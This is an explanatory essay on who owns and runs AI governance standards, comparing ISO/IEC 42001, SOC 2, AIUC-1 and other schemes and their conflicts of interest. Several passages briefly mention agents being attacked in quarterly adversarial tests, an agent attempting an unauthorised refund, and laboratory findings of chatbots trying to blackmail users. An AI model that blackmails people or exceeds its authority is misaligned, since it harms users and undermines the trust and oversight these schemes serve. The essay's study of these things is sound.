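# Federated and Proprietary Standards for Measuring AI Governance, and Who Owns a Standard Its First Builder Wrote

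## What makes a standard for AI governance federated or proprietary?

A standard for AI governance is a written set of requirements or measures for judging an organisation that builds or uses artificial intelligence, or one of its systems. International committees, government agencies, professional bodies, charities and start-ups all write such standards. A company that meets one usually gets a certificate, an auditor's report or a score, and customers and regulators rely on these because they cannot inspect the company themselves. Some standards are open to many independent bodies, which apply them under shared rules. Others have a single owner, who decides the text, picks the assessors and controls the mark.

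Most of these standards are voluntary, at least on paper. SOC 2, an American examination of how well a service company protects the data it handles, is also voluntary. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) describe how large buyers began to demand SOC 2 reports from their vendors, until the framework became all but compulsory.

Something similar may be starting in AI. On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord under which some of the largest AI companies are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define a qualified assessor or independence and has no rule for conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, so her objection is partly a sales pitch.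 But if the accord omits those definitions and rules, somebody's standard will have to supply them. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, reports related proposals in several US states; in April 2026, Virginia's legislature ordered a study of whether "independent verification organizations" for AI are feasible.

### From criteria to certificate

Assessment against a standard is older than AI and works in much the same way everywhere. Someone writes the criteria that a subject, either a company or a system, must meet to pass or earn a score. The subject produces evidence, and an assessor judges it against the criteria and issues a certificate, a report or a score. In many schemes, another body accredits the assessor, which means it vouches for the assessor's competence and impartiality.

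For software that ranks job applicants, Shea Brown, of the audit firm BABL AI, suggests something like a requirement that the rates at which the system selects people from different demographic groups stay within a stated tolerance, under a stated method of measurement. The company selling the software can then hand over its logs, an assessor can calculate the rates, and an employer considering the software can read the result, whereas nobody could audit a criterion such as "the system is fair."

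More broadly, Brown argues that accountants already have rules for all this. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on anything other than past financial accounts, separates five roles: the party responsible for the subject, the party who measures it, the party who commissions the work, the practitioner who gives an independent conclusion, and the people who will rely on that conclusion. One organisation can fill several of these roles, and setting them out makes it easier to see who is paying whom. The criteria must also be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The practitioner's conclusion can give one of two levels of assurance, and a logo on a website doesn't show which. "Reasonable" assurance is a positive opinion that the claim holds up. "Limited" assurance means only that nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the claim is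 materially wrong.

Standards differ in who checks the assessors. Accreditation bodies assess certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025). The British certifier BSI, for example, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by three such bodies, in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. No outside body accredits auditors for AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions). The start-up that wrote it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), accredits them itself. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, concludes that AIUC-1's claim to be a "standard" therefore rests on AIUC's own authority.

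### Management, behaviour and scores from outside

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows a buyer that an organisation has a conforming system of policies, risk processes and records, but it is not direct evidence of how any particular product performs. As Brown notes, a company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs.

Measuring behaviour requires testing the system. Researchers test models with HELM Safety, a benchmark from Stanford University. AIUC tests agents with thousands of adversarial scenarios that it derives from real incidents, according to Schellman, which collects the rest of the evidence for the certificate.

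An outside scorer, by contrast, can grade a company that never applied. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades the large AI developers in its AI Safety Index without needing their consent. The institute issues no certificate, and its grades depend heavily on what the companies publish or choose to disclose.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built an assessment of both how an AI system is managed and how it behaves. It uses interviews with the people around the system and an examination of its data, models and results. They tried it on a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They did not test whether better process causes better outcomes, but took it as a widely accepted premise and said that a rigorous test would need long studies across many fields. The premise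 is plausible, but anyone who reads a management certificate as evidence of safe behaviour is relying on it.

Usable criteria are also scarcest for behaviour. According to Brown, when the EU's Digital Services Act made audits compulsory for very large online platforms, the big accounting firms coped with the procedural questions, but the field struggled with the technical ones. Hardly any criteria existed for how a recommendation algorithm ought to behave, so each firm developed its own. Because of this shortage, whoever first writes workable criteria for behaviour has something that assessors, buyers and perhaps legislators all need.

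### Seven things that can be open or closed

"Federated" has no settled meaning in standard-setting. Its meaning here is close to the one in computing, where a federated login system lets one organisation accept identities that another has checked. Many parties share the criteria of a federated standard, and several independent bodies may apply it under common rules without one owner's permission. In a proprietary scheme, one owner controls both the standard and the certification, and so decides the text, the mark, the assessors and the price.

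Neither word means "open" or "secret". People who call a standard open often have only one kind of openness in mind, and there are several. In RTAU's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), British officials who had looked at certification in aviation, healthcare and other sectors distinguished openness about a scheme's goals, its definitions, its methods of assessment and its results. They also noted that transparency need not mean publishing everything. Questions of ownership need a finer division, into seven layers:

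- The text. Can anyone read, copy and adapt the document, and at what price?
- The criteria. Can an outsider learn exactly what a subject has to meet? An owner could publish a handsome summary and keep the pass mark back.
- The test items, meaning the particular prompts, tasks or questions. A rule that an agent must not reveal customer records can be public while the prompts that try to trick it stay secret.
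- Admission of assessors. Who may judge, and who decides that?
- The mark. Who grants the right to display it, and who can take it away?
- The results with their evidence. The public may see a logo, a full report, or the logs and test data underneath.
- Change control, the power to decide what goes into the next version.

Most real instruments are open on some of these layers and closed on others.

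| Instrument | Text | Criteria | Test items | Assessors | Mark | Results and evidence | Change control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Free | Public, as guidance | None | Nobody to admit | None | No certificates | NIST, a US federal agency |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO sells it | Known to anyone who buys the text | No fixed set; auditors choose what to sample | Many certifiers, under accreditation bodies | Each certifier issues its own certificate | Certificate often public, audit report usually private | International committee, by consensus |
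| SOC 2 | Free to read | Public | No fixed set; auditors design their own tests | Any licensed CPA firm | No certificate; a CPA signs a report | Report goes to the company's customers | AICPA, after public comment |
| AI Controls Matrix | Free to read | Public, with auditing guidelines | No fixed set | Registry accepts some outside certificates | Listing in the owner's registry | Public registry entries | Cloud Security Alliance, with volunteers |
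| AIUC-1 | Free to read | Public | AIUC runs the tests | Firms that AIUC accredits | AIUC issues it | Trustmark public; buyers ask for the report | AIUC, with a consortium |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the clearest example of a standard that mixes federated and proprietary features. A committee writes it by consensus and many certifiers may audit against it, but ISO sells the text, and the rulebook for certifiers costs 159 Swiss francs. AIUC-1 is nearly the reverse. Anyone can read the full standard online, but one company decides almost everything else, so free access alone doesn't make a standard federated.

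Whether a standard is federated or proprietary depends mainly on who admits assessors and who controls changes. By both criteria, ISO/IEC 42001 is federated and AIUC-1 is proprietary. AIUC-1 is proprietary even though AIUC takes advice widely. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) lists technical contributors from Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud and Cisco, among others, but contributors can influence a draft without having the power to block it or to license another certifier.

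SOC 2 is harder to classify as federated or proprietary. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) owns the criteria, but any accountant with a suitable licence from a state board may examine a company against them. The examination produces a report, not a certification, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Application is therefore close to federated, while the criteria still have a single owner, which consults the public on changes. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, describes draft criteria with new points on AI governance, prompt manipulation and data poisoning. The AICPA is taking public comments until January 15, 2027. If approved, the new version would apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, some fourteen months after the draft came out. By contrast, AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter, according to Sensiba, an accounting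 firm that audits against it. That speed is an advantage where the technology changes month by month, but it gives outsiders less time to object.

The framework from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the most open entry in the table. It has no certification path, as Zeltser points out, so there are no assessors to approve and no certification mark to protect. Any company can say it follows the framework, and nobody is responsible for checking whether it does.

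The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, owns the AI Controls Matrix but makes a good deal of its material freely available. Its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* sets out individual controls on an open page, with the steps an auditor should take to check them. The Alliance also runs a public registry of providers and their security controls. It already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates there, and in June 2026 it announced that listed companies could add the AIUC-1 trustmark. Using others' assessments in this way is federated behaviour of a sort, although the Alliance alone decides whose assessments count.

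Some organizations work with both federated and proprietary standards. BSI holds three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises audits of operational controls for AIUC-1. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA is piloting a joint assurance offering with AIUC and expects a full launch in early 2027. A scheme's position between the two poles can therefore change. For example, AIUC could hand accreditation to an outside body next year, and the table would then need updating.

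### What existing instruments cover

In July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared how well ten AI governance instruments work, including UNESCO's guidance on AI ethics, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, HELM Safety and a Swiss consumer label. They rated each one strong, partial or none on a series of dimensions and printed the ratings for seven.

Eight of the ten instruments in the sample rated strong on credibility and seven on measurement. Only four, including ISO/IEC 42001, rated strong on assurance, meaning independent checking. None rated strong on impact, because none requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it is for. A system could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's high-risk rules and the NIST framework together and still do its users no measurable good. Six of the ten provided no usable signal to the market, and only the Swiss Digital Trust Label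 rated strong on that criterion. The people whom AI systems affect most had little voice in nearly all of the instruments, with the exception of UNESCO's guidance.

Some of these ratings are debatable. ISO/IEC 42001 got "none" for market signal, which seems harsh because companies buy the certificate largely to show it to customers. But Papakonstantinou and colleagues mean something narrower, a sign that turns technical performance into terms a non-expert can act on, and the rating is defensible on that reading. Finding gaps also suited them, since they published the paper through the Digital Trust Council and end it by proposing a new tiered certification. The gap on benefit is the easiest to accept because readers can check it against the instruments' own requirements.

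The comparison rated only two of the five instruments in the table above, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. None of its seven columns covers who owns the text, who can admit assessors or who controls the next version. Papakonstantinou and colleagues do, however, want any new scheme to have independent governance and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results.

Those powers raise several questions. How does a single owner run a scheme, and what holds a federated standard together without one? Should the criteria be public, and should the test items? Can a buyer or a journalist check the evidence behind a certificate, or only the certificate? Does a standard weaken when assessors compete for business from the companies they judge? The writer of a standard can legally own some parts of it but not others, and this may change once a legislature adopts the text. Several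 well-known standards began with one person or a small team, and their later histories are relevant to whether the first builder should keep control.

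## How does a proprietary certification scheme work?

AIUC-1 is a useful scheme to follow from beginning to end because one young company, AIUC, runs nearly all of it. Rune Kvist, the first product hire at the AI developer Anthropic, founded AIUC with Brandon Wang and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of the AI evaluator METR. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported the company's launch in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to sell a standard, audits and liability insurance as a package. By September 2026 it had raised $40 million, according to Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*.

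The typical customer is a start-up that wants to sell an AI agent, such as a customer-support chatbot, to a bank or another large company. The buyer's security staff and lawyers ask whether the agent is safe and who pays if it isn't. The certificate is meant to answer the first question and the insurance the second. The start-up pays for both. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview with Kvist and Dattani, Kvist agreed that a year's certification costs somewhere from five figures to six, depending on the product. (The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, is an investor in AIUC.)

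The work divides as follows:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing and revising the requirements | AIUC, with advice from a consortium of buyers, vendors and researchers |
| Choosing which agent to certify | The vendor |
| Finding gaps and helping to close them | AIUC |
| Attacking the agent, at first and then every quarter | AIUC |
| Reviewing policies, code and logs | An auditor that AIUC accredits and the vendor chooses |
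| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Designing and pricing the insurance | AIUC |
| Paying claims | A partner insurer |

### What a vendor has to meet

The July 2026 version has 51 requirements in six domains: fifteen on accountability, twelve on safety, ten on security, eight on data and privacy, four on reliability and two on harm to society. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from many countries, reproduces them all. Each requirement comes with controls a vendor should have in place, others it may add, and the evidence an auditor will accept.

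The filing gives the example of an agent that tries to pay a refund without authority. One requirement is that the vendor restrict unsafe "tool calls", meaning the agent's use of other software. The vendor shows the auditor its configuration of permitted tools, its transaction limits and its records of past calls. It may also show, as supplementary evidence, that a person approves sensitive actions. Under a separate requirement, an outside tester tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The report gives the pass threshold, the findings and any retest, and the bank that wants to use the agent decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

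Some requirements that a buyer might take for granted are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and giving people a way to intervene in real time. A vendor must "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, but that wording is loose. Zeltser advises buyers to ask what testing was done for the safety and society domains, because paperwork alone can satisfy some controls there.

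Kvist explains part of this looseness by pointing out that a hospital and a retailer tolerate different risks. Much of AIUC-1 therefore concerns what a vendor must disclose, and the buyer judges whether what is disclosed is good enough. This is sensible, but one certified agent may be much less safe than another, and a buyer who looks only at the certificate won't know it.

### From the first gap analysis to the quarterly retest

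The vendor first chooses an agent to certify. Schellman suggests starting with the riskiest one. As Zeltser points out, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor has a good deal of discretion over what the certificate covers. AIUC did propose a definition in its filing, but it was for the Financial Stability Board's glossary.

AIUC then compares the agent with the requirements row by row and helps the vendor fix what is missing. Dattani said this took a large company a few hours of staff time. AIUC had to help its smallest customer, which had two or three employees, put the security measures in place. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks.

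AIUC draws its tests from a database of things that have gone wrong. After Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, for instance, AIUC added checks for hallucinations that cost money. It also uses laboratory findings, such as chatbots trying to blackmail a user. AIUC sorts these by type of harm and attack and combines them into scenarios. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports more than 5,000 scenarios, many of them variants of the same few techniques.

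Testing runs in rounds. Kvist said that some attacks succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round, and that the failure rate often falls by 90% once the vendor has added filters or monitoring, which would reduce a 25% rate to 2.5%. These figures come from the scheme's owner. A vendor can also be expected to do better on a retest after seeing where it failed, so a buyer can learn more from the drop about known attacks than about new ones.

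As Sensiba describes its own role, the auditor separately examines production code, configuration and logs, writes the final report and sends it to AIUC, which decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate lasts a year, provided the agent undergoes new tests every quarter. It is unclear what happens to a vendor that fails a quarterly test. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, found no published grace period or repair procedure, so a buyer should ask for the latest quarterly result along with the certificate.

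Six of the 51 requirements call for testing by "third parties", five of them at least every three months. Under the current model, AIUC does this testing itself. It is a third party to the vendor, but it also wrote the requirements, sells the testing that satisfies them, and judges the results.

AIUC borrows from older practice to accredit auditors. Sensiba, for example, holds a provisional accreditation while it completes a witness audit, in which the accrediting body watches a new firm at work. Both Schellman and BSI mention their national accreditations when they promote AIUC-1 audits, but those accreditations are for ISO/IEC 42001, so buyers should read auditors' credentials carefully.

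### What is public, and what "open source" would mean

AIUC publishes the requirements, the controls, the list of accepted evidence and a log of changes. Outsiders already build on this material. For example, Adversis' *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, an unofficial guide, lets readers filter the requirements by domain.

Some people call AIUC-1 open source, as TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) does. Free access to the text doesn't establish the permissions that term implies. AIUC itself proposed calling an AI system open source only if its terms allow people to use, study, modify and redistribute it. Anyone who plans to adapt the text of AIUC-1, or to sell a product that contains it, needs such terms in writing. Even a generous licence for the text wouldn't allow a rival to issue AIUC-1 certificates or accredit auditors.

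### How AIUC-1 spread

Recraft (2025), an image-generation company, announced its certificate in December 2025. AIUC accredited its first outside auditor, Schellman, only in February 2026. In the November 2025 interview, AIUC's founders still described the audits as their own work, so the earliest certificates probably received even less outside scrutiny than certificates do now.

In February 2026, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs took out the first insurance policy tied to the standard. Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind joined Schellman as auditors. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance opened its public registry to AIUC-1 certificates. Its entries now include the *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, a company that sells AI sales coaching. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, has also obtained a certificate.

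The most important step came on October 19, 2026, when the AICPA announced its joint offering with AIUC. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. The two standards fit together fairly well. A SOC 2 examination always covers security, and the company can choose to include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period of months. Neither type of report requires anyone to attack an AI agent and see what it does.

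In *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reports that the partners call their joint offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering may have a stronger claim to independence than AIUC-1 alone. A certified public accountant answers to a state board and to professional rules on independence, so AIUC would no longer be the only body with power over the assessor. But those rules bind only accountants. If AIUC goes on running the tests and issuing the certificates, the joint offering does not make either of those jobs more independent.

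AIUC also revises its requirements far more often than the AICPA revises the SOC 2 criteria, so a combined report will have to state which version of each it used.

### Why a single owner can do this well

Speed is the most obvious advantage. In January 2026 AIUC changed dozens of requirements and added a large group of controls for voice agents, which companies had begun to deploy widely. Resilient Cyber argues that established standards have not kept up with autonomous systems and that organisations have had to improvise. Its author belongs to AIUC's consortium and so is not neutral, but the complaint is fair, because a committee that needs consensus among national delegations can't issue new requirements every three months.

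A single owner can also keep the parts consistent. When AIUC learns of a new kind of failure, it can write a test for it, revise the requirement and pass the results to the insurer that sets the premium. Insurers need these results more than usual because they normally price a risk from years of claims, and for AI agents those claims hardly exist or come from systems nobody uses any more. Dattani proposes using the test results as substitute data. For example, a test measures how often an agent leaks personal records, and the insurer already knows roughly what a leak costs.

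Central testing also keeps vendors from shopping around for easier attacks, because only AIUC runs them, though vendors can still shop around for a lenient auditor. AIUC's critics tend to overlook this benefit. In a scheme with many certifiers, somebody has to keep all of them equally strict.

An owner can also insist on something that its customers didn't ask for. AIUC consulted more than 500 people, most of whom worried about their own companies: leaked data, bad advice, embarrassing outputs. Kvist said that the controversial part was harm to society, such as whether a coding tool makes large cyberattacks easier, because no individual buyer had much reason to pay for that check. AIUC put it in anyway, reasoning that one disaster could set back the whole industry. A consortium of buyers with a vote might well have left it out. (The same power would let AIUC take it out again.)

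Adversarial testing is expensive, and the incident database, engineers and quarterly revisions also need funding. AIUC pays for them with investors' capital, certification fees and, it hopes, insurance commissions.

### One company in every role

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 framework, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that such integration creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser, who has written about security certifications since before SOC 2, considers this chain of incentives the most important question about AIUC-1. He compares it with credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

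AIUC's conflict of interest begins before the test, because it finds the gaps in a vendor's defences, helps to close them and then judges whether they are closed. The rules for accredited certifiers of management systems forbid this combination, since people tend to approve of their own advice. AIUC also has a commercial reason to approve. A vendor it refuses pays no renewal fee and buys no insurance, and with fewer certificates in circulation, other buyers are less likely to ask for one.

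In its filing, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". Even if everyone at AIUC is honest, its scenarios could omit a whole class of attack. Every certified agent might then be vulnerable to that attack, and there is no second tester to notice.

### Does the insurance correct the incentive?

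When Labenz raised the credit-rating problem, Kvist answered that Moody's had no direct financial stake in its ratings beyond its reputation, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". If AIUC certifies bad agents, Kvist argued, it will suffer from the insurance claims that follow.

How much it would suffer depends on the contract. Dattani said that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs, prices and sells policies on behalf of insurers, who put up the capital and pay the claims. AIUC receives a commission that depends on how profitable the policies are, so after large losses it gets much less, or nothing. Dattani said AIUC preferred this to having its own balance sheet. Why You Should Join, an admiring newsletter about start-ups, also reports that a partner insurer issues the policies, with limits of up to $50 million. Mindgard names Beazley as one of the partners.

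As a hypothetical example, suppose AIUC places fifty policies at a premium of $500,000 each and earns a 20% commission, all of it dependent on results. Premiums total $25 million, and AIUC's commission is $5 million. If one agent then causes a $50 million loss, AIUC forgoes its $5 million, a tenth of the loss, and the insurers bear the rest. If only half of the commission depends on results, AIUC's share is a twentieth. In either case it keeps the certification fees, which at $100,000 a client would be another $5 million.

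So the claim that losses would hit AIUC directly is only partly true. It can lose its commission, but no more. It has nothing directly at stake when a certified vendor buys no insurance, and Dattani himself thinks many low-risk products won't need any. It also doesn't pay for harm above the policy limit. Kvist expects that governments will have to back the market for the very largest disasters, as the US government does for nuclear power, and the insurance gives AIUC little extra reason to be strict about those.

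Kvist's second answer, which I find harder to dismiss, was that insurers would refuse to work with AIUC after large losses, and it would go out of business. That is a serious threat for a start-up, but it is a threat to reputation and future income, which the rating agencies also faced.

The better defence of the scheme is that the insurer has a reason to check AIUC's work. An insurer with $50 million at risk has good reason to examine the tests, ask for the raw results and raise the premium if they look weak. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends compulsory liability insurance for AI developers because it would put insurers' own capital behind the assessment of risk. In AIUC's model, one company assesses the risk and another puts up the capital, so this safeguard depends on how well the insurer checks the assessment. An insurer that has sold few of these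 policies and has a large, diversified business elsewhere may not check very carefully yet.

AIUC's founders favour two precedents from insurance. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company inspected houses in Philadelphia in the 1750s, and insurers later funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical goods. In both cases the insurers who would pay for fire damage also paid for the inspections, whereas with AIUC-1 the company being inspected pays. A buyer would learn more about AIUC's incentives from its commission contract and the share of applicants it turns away than from these precedents.

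### Other owners, other terms

A proprietary scheme need not belong to a business. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, runs CertifAIEd, which assesses the ethics of AI systems under headings such as transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE publishes the criteria, so anyone can read and criticise them, but its terms forbid others to alter them or use them commercially. IEEE also decides who may carry out the assessments, and its certificate authorises a named individual to do so for two years. CertifAIEd is proprietary in much the same way as AIUC-1, although its owner has no shareholders and doesn't sell insurance.

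A proprietary scheme depends on one owner, who may stop running it. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a reference site about software quality, warns that a single small company drives the standard. If AIUC failed or lost interest, the published requirements would survive, but nobody else would have the authority to renew a certificate.

In 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released Perspective API, an online service that scores from 0 to 1 how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. Jigsaw built it to help websites moderate discussions, but researchers then adopted it to measure language models. In 2020 Samuel Gehman and colleagues used it for RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing how readily a model produces toxic text, and many later papers reported Perspective scores as the measure of toxicity. Google had never offered it as a standard and kept improving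 the model behind it. In 2023 Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues used the newer version of Perspective to rescore the models in HELM, Stanford's benchmark, and the ranking changed even though the models' outputs were the same.

Jigsaw is withdrawing Perspective and has said the service will not run beyond 2026. Users can switch to other classifiers, such as OpenAI's moderation service, or have a language model grade the text, but these produce different scores. Unless Google releases the old model, nobody will be able to rerun the published measurements or score new systems on the same scale.

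## How does a federated standard work?

Separate bodies in many countries write ISO/IEC 42001, audit against it and supervise the auditors, so it doesn't depend on any one company the way Perspective depended on Google. If a certification firm closed, its clients could transfer their certificates to a competitor, and the standard would stay in use. Dividing the work this way makes the standard durable but also slow to change.

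### Who writes the text

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, are non-governmental organisations in Geneva. Their joint committee on AI wrote ISO/IEC 42001. Each member country sends its national standards body to the committee, such as BSI for the United Kingdom or DIN for Germany. Forty-five countries take part and another 25 observe, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a University of Oxford interview study by Roberts and Ziosi.

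A new standard starts as a proposal, and the member countries vote on whether to take it up. Experts from the national delegations then write a draft. Each national body collects comments from companies, universities, ministries and charities, and submits them as a single national position. The experts redraft, often several times, before the countries vote on the final text. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Every country has one vote, whatever its size. ISO calls the result consensus, meaning that no important group still firmly objects, though some may be unhappy.

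All this usually takes 18 to 36 months. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and their role largely ended there. ISO does not inspect companies or award certificates, as the think tank CEPA points out.

### Who checks the auditors

Private certification bodies audit companies against the standard. An auditor first reads the company's policies and plans, then returns to interview staff and sample records. The certification body then decides whether to issue a certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each year between full audits.

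A certification body that wants accreditation must let a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or ANAB in the United States, inspect its work. Assessors visit its office, examine its records of past audits and watch its staff audit a client on site. They apply two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers all certifiers of management systems and bans them from advising a client and then certifying it. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI, which ISO/IEC (2025) describe as a way for certifiers to demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. If the assessors find serious faults, the accreditation body can suspend the certifier's accreditation.

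The accreditation bodies of different countries evaluate one another every few years. Those that pass sign an International Accreditation Forum arrangement to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own. Suppose a hospital in Singapore is buying software from a company in Leeds, and the company shows a certificate from a British certifier that UKAS has accredited. The hospital has never heard of the certifier, but Singapore's accreditation body has already agreed that UKAS's accreditation is as good as its own.

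Accreditation bodies join this arrangement for particular kinds of certification, so the hospital should still check that the arrangement covers AI management systems in this case. It binds only the accreditation bodies, so a customer or a foreign regulator can still ask for more.

An auditor can issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation. BSI presented ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers, but it protects only buyers who look for an accreditation body's mark on the certificate. ISO and IEC did not publish this rulebook until July 2025, nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001, and by then BSI had already certified companies such as KPMG Australia. UKAS accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, BSI, only in January 2026.

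BSI also shows that the roles are not fully separate. As the national standards body, it casts the British vote on the text and sells the British edition, and it also earns fees by certifying companies against that text. AIUC combines roles in a similar way, but BSI has only one of 45 votes, UKAS can withdraw its accreditation, and dissatisfied clients can go to another certifier.

### What a 42001 certificate covers

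The certificate concerns how an organisation manages AI. The company has to define which of its activities the management system covers, assign responsibility, assess risks and effects on people, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond when something goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and information for users. The company may leave out a control if it explains why.

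An insurer that uses AI to sort claims might decide that a person must review every rejected claim within five days. The auditor would sample rejected claims, check the dates and ask the reviewers what they do. If half the reviews were missing, the insurer would have to fix the problem to get or keep its certificate. But the auditor wouldn't work out how many rejections were wrong. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate, and the insurer chooses its own targets.

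The insurer also chooses the scope. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for parts of their AI operations, and CEPA lists OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the other holders. A buyer should read the scope statement, because a certificate for one division of a company doesn't cover another division's products.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not satisfy the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement, to have a quality management system. The European Commission concluded that the standard would not meet this requirement because it and the Act differ fundamentally over what "risk" means and what the management system is for. ISO's general vocabulary defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For example,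 an AI system that wrongly rejects valid insurance claims could pose little risk to the insurer's objectives but a serious risk to its customers.

### The Common Criteria

Governments have run a federated scheme for computer security, the Common Criteria, since the late 1990s. It replaced separate American, Canadian and European rulebooks so that the maker of a firewall or a smart card wouldn't need a new evaluation in every country. Anyone can download the text for free.

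The vendor first writes down what the product protects, against which threats and by what means. For many types of product, a "protection profile" supplies a shared list of requirements. A licensed laboratory then examines the product, and a national certification body, usually a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. There are seven levels of evaluation, from basic tests of the product's functions to a formal mathematical treatment of its design. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more rigorously, not that the product has more security features.

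About thirty countries have agreed to accept one another's certificates, although some of them issue none themselves. The agreement used to reach up to the fourth level. In 2014 the members cut the general limit to the second, and now go further only when a product meets a profile that they have developed together. They wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce, and the deeper evaluations relied heavily on each laboratory's judgement. (European states recognise higher levels among themselves.)

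Evaluation has been expensive and slow. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported costs from roughly $100,000 at the second level to several hundred thousand dollars at the fourth, where the work could take up to two years. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a fourth-level certificate in October 2002, a year after Microsoft began selling its successor, Windows XP. The profile behind that certificate assumed well-behaved users and only casual attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer worried about determined attackers would have learned little from it. The American scheme has since moved from levels to narrower profiles for each type of product, and expects laboratories to finish within about six months.

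AI products change faster than operating systems did. People interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi pointed out that a certificate for a language model might lose its value soon after it is issued, and that certifying the organisation may be better. ISO/IEC 42001 takes this approach, but it leaves the model itself largely unexamined.

### The wait for the EU's AI standards

A slow committee is mostly an inconvenience when its standard is voluntary, but it can delay a law that relies on the standard, as has happened in the EU. A provider that follows a "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to meet the AI Act rules that the standard covers. The Commission requests these standards, and two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them through national delegations, much as ISO does. The presumption starts when the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.

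The Commission requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By that update, the Commission had cited one standard and the rest were still in development.

The only such standard that exists is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026 and that the presumption of conformity took effect on October 14. That was three years and five months after the request.

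Other drafts are well behind. The draft on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, went out for public comment on May 28, 2026, although CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists February 12, 2025, as the due date for that step. The German comment period on the risk management draft ran until November 11, 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that a standard could skip the final vote if the public comment round went well. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next edition, so a flaw that a critic had correctly identified could still end up in the published standard. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members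 warned of damage to consensus. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely for the one on risk management.

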